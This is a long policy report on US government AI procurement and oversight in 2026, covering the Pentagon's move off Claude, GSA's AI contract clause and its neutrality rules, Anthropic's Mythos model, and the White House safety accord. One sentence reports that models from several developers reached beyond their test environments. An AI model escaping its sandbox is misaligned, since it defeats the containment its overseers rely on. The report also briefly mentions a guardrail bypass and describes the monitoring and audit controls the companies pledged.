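People outside OpenAI protested the February agreement, including with a display of "killer robots" near the Capitol on March 6. The company later held listening sessions for its staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help write general rules. It published the rules on July 8 with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which says they apply to OpenAI's Pentagon work and are consistent with the February restrictions. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

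The rules on surveillance are more detailed than before. OpenAI will not support using its tools to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them. OpenAI also considers more than whether a person formally approves each decision, because a reviewer who is overloaded or cannot understand the system may defer to it.

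OpenAI's July principles are less restrictive on weapons than the red line it announced in February, a promise not to "direct autonomous weapons systems". Under the principles, human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", and the company does not categorically rule out targeting. Suppose a commander sends a drone over a ten-kilometre square for two hours, allowing it to attack only tanks, and the drone picks and strikes individual tanks without asking anyone. The February promise appears to rule out using OpenAI's model for this job, but the July principles might allow it because a person chose the type of target, the area and the time limit. OpenAI would still give the request extra scrutiny.

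OpenAI's position is now fairly close to the Pentagon's own standard of appropriate human judgment. Like Michael, the company declines to draw a firm line between offensive and defensive uses. That may be sensible, since a missile defence system may have only seconds to act. But OpenAI's position is a considerably weaker promise than the short version, which the company still uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still quoted the three limits in their original words in late November.

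OpenAI plans to build "case law" by applying the principles to particular requests. It has promised to share these precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows, but not with the public. In August, OpenAI announced $5 million in training and other support to help official oversight bodies examine government use of AI. Such bodies could be better placed than a supplier to check classified work, if agencies let them see it.

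### Moving off Claude

Hegseth's February 27 order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to identify targets, among other things, according to press reports cited by The Intercept.

People familiar with the system told the BBC that analysts used Palantir's Maven platform to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models to find possible military targets. They said officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. The account appears in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. It is compatible with Michael's claim that people do most of the work on targets, if the models suggested candidates that analysts then investigated, but it suggests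 that Claude was useful for more than drafting.

The Pentagon could not switch quickly. In mid-March, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed exemptions from the deadline for critical missions with "no viable alternative". Units had to submit a plan for managing the risk, and systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence were to remove Claude first. Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. A procurement lawyer quoted in Financial Express's *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* thought most contractors would find it very hard to certify their entire supply chain, and expected many to request waivers.

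On September 10, about two weeks after the original deadline, Michael said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved. He told reporters that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, the Pentagon announced it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

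The BBC's sources, who included former officials and contractors, said that Claude was widely used and that the military had still been using it the week before that announcement, in operations against Iran as well as in research and intelligence. This does not necessarily contradict Michael, because the last 10% could have included important work. The Pentagon did not explain what it was counting, and the percentage of systems moved is weak evidence of how much people relied on those that remained.

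By November, Michael was saying that giving up Anthropic's models had not been hard. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, drew the opposite conclusion from the delay, and told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play". The timetable supports Kahn's view, since a department that called Anthropic a danger to national security would presumably have removed its models sooner if that had been easy.

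Changing models also carries risks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that staff who have learned to spot Claude's mistakes may keep looking for those while its replacement makes different ones. Staff with the most customised workflows have the most to relearn. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he did not mention any test of accuracy.

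Some use of Claude may continue. When CNBC asked on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using it at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He added that it was not being used for "those things that they refuse to do". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. His answer is narrower than the October statement that all use had ceased, and would allow uses such as finding software vulnerabilities.

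Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management". That complaint goes beyond the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute. He may have meant the company's standard policy, which would apply to many defence contractors, rather than the looser version for the Pentagon's platform partners.

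## Rules on political bias and permitted use in civilian AI contracts

A week after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, GSA published a draft contract clause that would have licensed civilian agencies to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much the same freedom the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. The draft also required suppliers to keep their models politically neutral, a condition that began with a July 2025 executive order. GSA revised the clause twice after suppliers and civil liberties groups objected. The version in force since October 19, 2026 omits most of the neutrality language and very probably the licence too.

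### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in the pictures it generated, apparently Google's Gemini in early 2024. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles":

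- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

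If a Labor Department analyst asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the model should summarise the evidence and state that economists disagree. It should not favour one side because its developer has a view on wages. If the analyst asks for the best case for a higher minimum wage, a one-sided answer is fine because the analyst requested one. A developer could even build in a preference, as long as users can easily find out about it, for example in a published system prompt.

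The principles are harder to reconcile when politicians dispute a well-supported finding. A truthful answer on whether vaccines cause autism will please some politicians more than others, but a compromise answer would fail the truth-seeking test. The order also calls DEI a dogma and gives no example from the political right, so suppliers had some reason to wonder whether officials would apply it evenly.

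GSA put OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models on its price schedule about two weeks after Trump signed the order. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency was looking for models with "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Nobody had yet set out how to check models for such bias.

### What OMB required

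OMB turned the order into purchasing instructions on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. The instructions cover new and existing contracts, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

OMB relied mainly on documentation from suppliers. An agency must obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar technical summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases, the agency may also want details of the model's training, its system prompt and the results of bias tests. OMB told agencies not to demand model weights or other sensitive technical data. It also recognised that a reseller may know little about how a model works, so the information available depends on whether the developer cooperates.

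These demands are modest for a frontier AI company, which already publishes much of this material, but the penalties are more serious. OMB told agencies to make compliance a material condition of eligibility and payment, so a supplier that misrepresents its model could face a claim for defrauding the government. Under Trump's order, a supplier that breaks the principles and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time must also pay for removing its model.

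### Three versions of one clause

GSA wrote its own clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for the contracts through which most civilian agencies buy AI. Holland & Knight (2026) date the first circulated draft to January 2026, before the public break with Anthropic, so the clause did not start as a response to that break. GSA released the March 6 draft during the dispute, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the clause and the dispute together.

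GSA published a second version for formal comment on June 17 and issued the final version on September 28. The final version is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent.

| Item | March draft | June proposal | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The work defined in the contract or order | A licence to use the model, probably with the June limits |
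| Refusals | None based on the supplier's "discretionary policies" | Ban on refusals removed | No sign that the ban returned |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Supplier must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign components | Prohibited | Preference for US-controlled models, with incidental foreign parts allowed | Same preference, with some relief for open models |
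| Training on government data | Prohibited without written permission | Prohibited, as is selling the data | Prohibited unless the contract expressly allows it |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four types of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | Same, but GSA must explain a finding it acts on | Automated tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
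| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The training ban, which M-25-22 already required, changed least. It burdens suppliers little compared with the other terms. The final clause also lets a supplier keep general improvements to its technology that do not contain or reveal government data, according to Mondaq (2026).

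### The lawful-purpose licence

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose for the length of the contract. Under the draft, a model "must not refuse" to produce an answer or analysis because of its supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights.

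That last sentence would have made the ban on refusals narrower than it looks. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to draft letters, and an official asks it to rank local reporters by how hostile they are to the agency. If the request is lawful, a supplier whose usage policy forbids profiling journalists could not enforce that policy, and would have to remove any filter that blocked the request. But if the model declined because of its training, the supplier would not have to change it. It might be hard to tell whether a filter or the model's training had caused a refusal.

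Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warns that the ban could override safety guardrails, partly because GSA never defined "discretionary policies". For example, a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents is also a company's choice, and a government toxicologist may have a lawful reason to ask for them. Yet in the same draft, GSA wanted suppliers to notify it within seven days if they weakened their guardrails, so it apparently valued some guardrails, though it didn't say which.

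In June, GSA removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The replacement licence is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It covers only the model's commercially available features, unless the parties specify otherwise. Under this wording, an order for drafting letters would not cover using the model to rank reporters.

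There is good but indirect evidence that the lawful-purpose licence stayed out of the final clause. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) confirms that the government gets a licence to use the model but doesn't describe the licence's limits. Mondaq counts three changes between June and September to the intellectual property provisions, which contain the licence. All three protect suppliers' ownership, and none widens the government's permitted uses. Lawyers had treated the lawful-purpose licence as one of the biggest problems with the March draft, so they would almost certainly have noticed its return.

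An agency can still get broad permission by writing a broad order. If an order covers "administrative and analytical support", an official could argue that ranking reporters is analysis. Permitted use therefore now depends on the wording of each order rather than on GSA's standard clause. A supplier can negotiate that wording, but outsiders will rarely see it.

Suppliers also have few ways to enforce a usage policy once an agency has signed. The clause overrides any commercial terms that conflict with it. GSA's general rules for commercial purchases, reproduced in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, also stop a supplier from suspending the government's rights on its own. The supplier must keep working during a dispute, as under most Pentagon contracts, and cannot add restrictions on the government's rights after the award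 unless the government agrees. A civilian agency therefore has considerable protection against a supplier's veto even without the March licence.

### How the neutrality rule shrank

GSA's March draft was stricter than Trump's order in two ways. It prohibited intentional partisan judgments without repeating the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. It also charged suppliers for the removal of noncompliant models, without the order's requirement that suppliers first get time to fix the problem. But suppliers only had to make "commercial efforts" to comply.

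In June, GSA dropped DEI as an example of dogma but made the duty stricter. Suppliers now had to "ensure" neutrality, and GSA listed ways they might introduce bias, including their choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the new notice and cure period as a meaningful improvement for suppliers. But no developer can guarantee that every answer is neutral, so a supplier that signed would probably have been in breach from the start.

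The final clause contains a much weaker duty and drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. It requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity on factual questions, and to acknowledge uncertainty (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This is close to the order's truth-seeking principle.

The testing provisions keep some of the original idea. Agencies can still ask for documents on how a supplier tests against the unbiased AI principles, although the clause no longer lists those principles. GSA also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term it does not seem to have defined, and a supplier could fail this test even after passing every accuracy test.

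The new suspension terms also favour the government. Under the June wording, an agency could stop using a model until its supplier had dealt with a performance problem, but now it can stop at any time without identifying a fault. This may matter little in practice, because agencies had always been free to leave a chatbot unused.

By contrast, the 25% cap makes the financial threat very small for a cheap order. On the $150,000 annual bill in the earlier OneGov example, a supplier could owe at most $37,500 for removal. If GSA applied the clause to Google's 47-cent offer, the cap would be about 12 cents.

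### Who got what they asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June version, and suppliers got much of what they wanted. Several objected that the clause held companies responsible for models they did not control. A contractors' coalition quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) argued that a firm reselling or integrating someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The final clause requires reasonable efforts instead of a guarantee.

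Nvidia wanted duties to apply only to companies that handle government data, because the publisher of an open model may never know that an agency is using it. GSA largely agreed. A subcontractor now takes on duties only if it handles government data, and contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose code and training data are public as well as their weights. Open-weight models, which publish only their weights, do not get this exception, although more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter in July defending open-weight models in particular.

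Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to write one for the whole government and that a platform provider should not be responsible for other companies' models. GSA went ahead with the rule, and contractors can still be responsible for a model they do not control, according to Legal 500. Their duty is somewhat clearer, however, because the rule tells them to use best efforts in vetting subcontractors.

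PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and asked for a clearer scope and a phased start. The final clause has a clearer scope. It applies only when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature", and it excludes a contractor's own back-office use. GSA did not phase in the start, and the clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations three weeks after it was issued. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts in a November update, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

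Civil liberties groups had also objected to the neutrality rules. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version will do much less harm, but could still let an official "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The "Hallelujah" in the title is from Tillipman, the procurement scholar, who thought removing the principles showed how unworkable they were technically and contractually. She had also proposed a test for deciding which usage records reveal how the government works, and GSA adopted a very similar one.

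The comments don't prove that GSA gave way only because of industry pressure, since its officials may have concluded on their own that they could not enforce the March terms. But the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) had warned that heavy burdens could drive companies out of the government market, and GSA needed them to stay. The Pentagon got its lawful-use term from one company at a time, in private, while GSA was trying to write one rule for the whole market and had to let everyone object.

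### Measuring neutrality

A neutrality condition works as a contract term only if both sides can tell when a supplier has broken it. Anthropic published one possible test in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with the two requests in each pair taking opposite sides. For example, one request might ask why the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and the other why the Republicans' is. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused.

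| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

These models are now old, but the design is still useful because it doesn't require agreement on where the political centre is. A model fails if it writes a lively essay for one side and three perfunctory paragraphs for the other, whichever side it favours.

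The scores would be difficult to turn into a pass/fail test, though. A threshold of 90% would have excluded GPT-5 and admitted both Claude models, on a test that Anthropic designed and Claude Sonnet graded. Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, whose judgments matched Sonnet's 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. With that much disagreement about what counts as even-handed, a gap of a few points between suppliers is weak grounds for ending a contract, although Llama's score of 66% is a more convincing difference.

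The result also depends heavily on what one measures. In a 2025 Stanford study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models and asked which way the answers leaned. People, including many Democrats, mostly saw a lean to the left. The study used 30 questions and somewhat different models, so it does not contradict Anthropic's scores. A model can help both sides equally when they ask for an argument and still sound left-wing when asked directly about policy.

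An agency could reasonably use such tests to compare models and to notice when an update changes their answers. Using a secret benchmark to declare a supplier in breach, as GSA's March draft would have allowed, would be much harder to defend. Secrecy stops companies from training to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is politically biased.

### Whether companies changed their models

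Some companies paid more visible attention to political bias after Trump signed the order. OpenAI published its own evaluation three months later, in October 2025, and Anthropic followed in November. Both evaluations came out before OMB told agencies what evidence to collect, and both would be convenient to give a federal buyer.

Both companies had started work on political bias before the order. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which included taking an objective point of view by default. The companies also had commercial reasons to care, since roughly half of their potential American customers would dislike a chatbot that seemed to favour the other party. Judging by the timing, the order probably encouraged them to publish measurements, but there is no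 good public evidence that it made any company retrain a model.

The government does not appear to have ended any company's contract for breaking the neutrality principles. Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he ordered agencies to drop it, but the Pentagon then relied on supply chain law. Anthropic's own test of political bias had put Claude within three points of the highest score.

### The First Amendment argument

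The constitutional objection is that deciding how a model handles political questions is a kind of editorial judgment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the government may not force a different balance of views on them. Courts have not settled whether training a chatbot is expression in the same way. If it is, penalising a company because its model expresses a "dogma" the government has named looks like viewpoint discrimination.

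Supporters of the rules reply that a buyer may specify what it buys. An agency can require a briefing it commissions to be accurate and impartial, while the writer remains free to publish something else elsewhere. Trump made this distinction in the order, writing that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy ones that sacrifice truth to ideology. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which let the government fund family planning clinics on condition that they did not counsel patients on abortion within the funded programme.

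*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limits that power. The government had required groups that took its money for fighting HIV to adopt a policy against prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because it governed the groups' own speech outside the programme.

These cases suggest that the government can require a neutral system prompt for its own users, because that leaves the public's version of the AI unchanged. A condition on training is more doubtful if the company trains one model for everyone, because the condition would also affect private customers. A separate government version, like Claude Gov, would avoid this problem, but smaller developers might not be able to afford one.

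GSA's final clause mentions training, but it is much easier to defend than the order because accuracy and objectivity are not political viewpoints. The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" is harder to defend. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a supplier over content they choose to call ideological. Since an agency can now suspend a model at any time, it would not have to disclose an ideological objection, and the supplier would have trouble proving in court that this was the reason.

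## Government use of Anthropic's Mythos and the safety commitments of 2026

In February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Seven weeks later, his chief of staff and his Treasury secretary met Dario Amodei to discuss how the government could use the company's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and agencies wanted it even though the Pentagon still called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Because of Mythos, the White House also moved towards testing AI before release, less than a year and a half after Trump had ended developers' duty to report their safety tests.

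### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had usually worked without human guidance. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. It also combined several weaknesses in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

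An attacker could use the same abilities, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had counted more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The figures for open-source software are more informative because outside security firms checked most of the sample. Mythos had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as serious. Reviewers examined 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. Anthropic also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found Mythos to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated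 cyberattacks from start to finish.

Repairs went much more slowly. Of roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, 75 had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access to powerful models may divert money and attention from upgrading the systems those models can be used to attack, and these numbers support that argument.

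### Which agencies used it

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and it offered national security customers free help. On April 17, Amodei met at the White House with Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, whose department had dropped Claude in March. An official told Fortune (2026) that the government would need a period of technical evaluation before using any new technology.

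The National Security Agency (NSA) was apparently already using Mythos. According to *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026), two people told Axios that the NSA had the model, and another said it was used more widely within the intelligence community. According to other press reports, OMB was preparing rules for agencies that wanted Mythos, and NASA was beginning to deploy it only weeks after restricting Claude.

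In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to customise Mythos and guide its use in offensive cyber operations. One source thought the model would help the agency break into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* said it was unclear whether the engineers had worked on live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. Anthropic had presented Glasswing as a defensive programme, although its policy for Pentagon platforms already allowed offensive cyber work.

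Federal agencies' access to Mythos was erratic. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were pressing for the model, but the White House had not said whether they could have it. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

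### Whether the Pentagon contradicted itself

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one department was using Anthropic's best model while arguing in court that the company might sabotage its software. Emil Michael responded on CNBC on May 1 that Mythos was a "separate national security moment". He said the whole government had to strengthen its networks because the model was so good at finding and patching vulnerabilities, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. Anthropic remained a supply chain risk. ThreatCluster's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Anthropic's Mythos Remains a Supply Chain Risk*, a summary of press coverage, adds that Michael described any use of Mythos as analysis rather than operational deployment.

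For defensive work, this distinction is reasonable. If Mythos reports a flaw in a Pentagon server, an engineer can reproduce it before anyone acts, so the Pentagon does not have to trust Anthropic very much. An officer using Claude during a battle may not have time to check. But Michael's explanation fits poorly with the later report about the NSA, because customising a model for hacking operations, with the supplier's engineers in the building, goes well beyond analysis.

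In her August ruling, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the government's interest in working with Anthropic on Mythos was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She said the government had submitted no evidence to explain why it would want to work with a company it considered a threat.

Lin's objection is strong against the claim that Anthropic might poison its models, but weaker against the Pentagon's other complaint, that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some lawful tasks. An agency could believe that complaint and still want Mythos for tasks the model does not refuse. The D.C. Circuit later accepted the complaint as sufficient under Section 4713. The NSA also did not necessarily break the Pentagon's order in April, because components had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Adopting a new Anthropic product during that period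 was still odd for a department that had called the removal urgent.

The administration never settled on one position. Curi (2026) reported on September 3, in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, that officials were "not entirely aligned" on the company. A day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on Anthropic's status, Michael had written on X that the company was still a supply chain risk (*Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Milwaukee Sun).

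### How Claude returned to civilian agencies

On March 26, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos, Lin issued the injunction that lifted the ban on civilian agencies. The government's need for the model therefore cannot explain the end of the ban. But the court could not make agencies buy anything, and Mythos gave officials a new reason to deal with the company.

The White House gave agencies little help with the decision, and they had to weigh a court order against the president's statement that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had moved to disable Claude after Trump's post, later awarded Anthropic a contract without competition, which has raised questions. By October, Wilkinson judged that Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid.

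GSA completed Claude's return to federal purchasing by letting the $1 offer run an extra month and then signing a discounted agreement on October 27 that is open to every federal agency. Agencies may therefore buy Claude again, but because the agreement has no minimum purchase, it doesn't show how many have.

### Early access for the Commerce Department

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates the models' capabilities and security. At the end of June, Meta was the only major American developer without such an agreement.

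The agreements are voluntary, and no federal contract is known to depend on them. Companies have some reason to support them, since a government tester may catch a problem before customers do. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI has publicly supported federal testing, possibly through this centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

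### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed an order that gave the NSA a larger role in testing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at hacking and wants to give it to several banks. Under Trump's order, the company can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before the banks receive it, and work with them to choose which banks should get it first. The company can also skip these steps without penalty, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing.

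One earlier draft of the order would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and another asked for 90 days of access. David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, had lobbied against the earlier language and called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. He also said the order was meant for large jumps in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and would not cover routine updates, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

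*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials and the leading companies agreed on the detailed framework at the White House on August 4, but the government did not publish it. A month later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let companies train their models for those tasks. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part and how officials help choose a company's first customers.

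Trump's order does not make participation a condition of any contract, but TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) warns that companies with federal business may find it an unofficial requirement. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government's role in choosing early customers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. There is no public evidence that an agency has withheld a contract from a company for refusing a review. But these companies had just watched the administration try to exclude Anthropic from all federal work, and they might reasonably decide that refusing is too risky.

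### The export order

Ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory licensing under his order, the Commerce Department imposed it on Anthropic under export law. Lutnick told the company on June 12 that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos or to Fable, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The rule covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models for its customers.

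The government issued the order after Amazon found a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). If that is right, the order treated Anthropic more harshly than its competitors for a common weakness. But a bypass mattered more for Fable because its underlying model was so capable.

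Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic made these promises while its best products were unavailable, so they are voluntary only in a narrow sense.

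OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government therefore had considerable influence, independent of its contracts, over when companies could sell their models.

### The White House Accord

Worries about hacking grew over the summer, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised four layers of control:

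- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duty, although the signatories accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a turn away from the government scrutiny Trump had ordered in June.

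On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

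The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies are also setting the standards themselves, and each will choose and pay its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. One company could hire a specialist to try to break its controls while another paid for a review of its paperwork, and both would have kept their promise. Under the published terms, the auditor reports its findings to the company's board, and the company does not have to show them to the government or the public.

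A named auditor and a fixed date are more than most voluntary pledges include. On January 1, outsiders will be able to check whether a company has announced an auditor, though it will be much harder to judge how good the auditor is.

### How much of the repealed system has returned

| Measure | What developers do | Compulsory? | Who checks | Condition of a federal contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
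| Biden's reporting duty, ended in January 2025 | Report large training runs, security measures and test results | Yes | Commerce Department, from developers' reports | No |
| Commerce testing agreements | Share early versions of models | No | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None known |
| Executive Order 14409 | Offer up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber abilities | No | NSA and other agencies | Not in the order |
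| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Fix security risks, coordinate releases, report malicious activity | Backed by the threat of export controls | Commerce Department | No |
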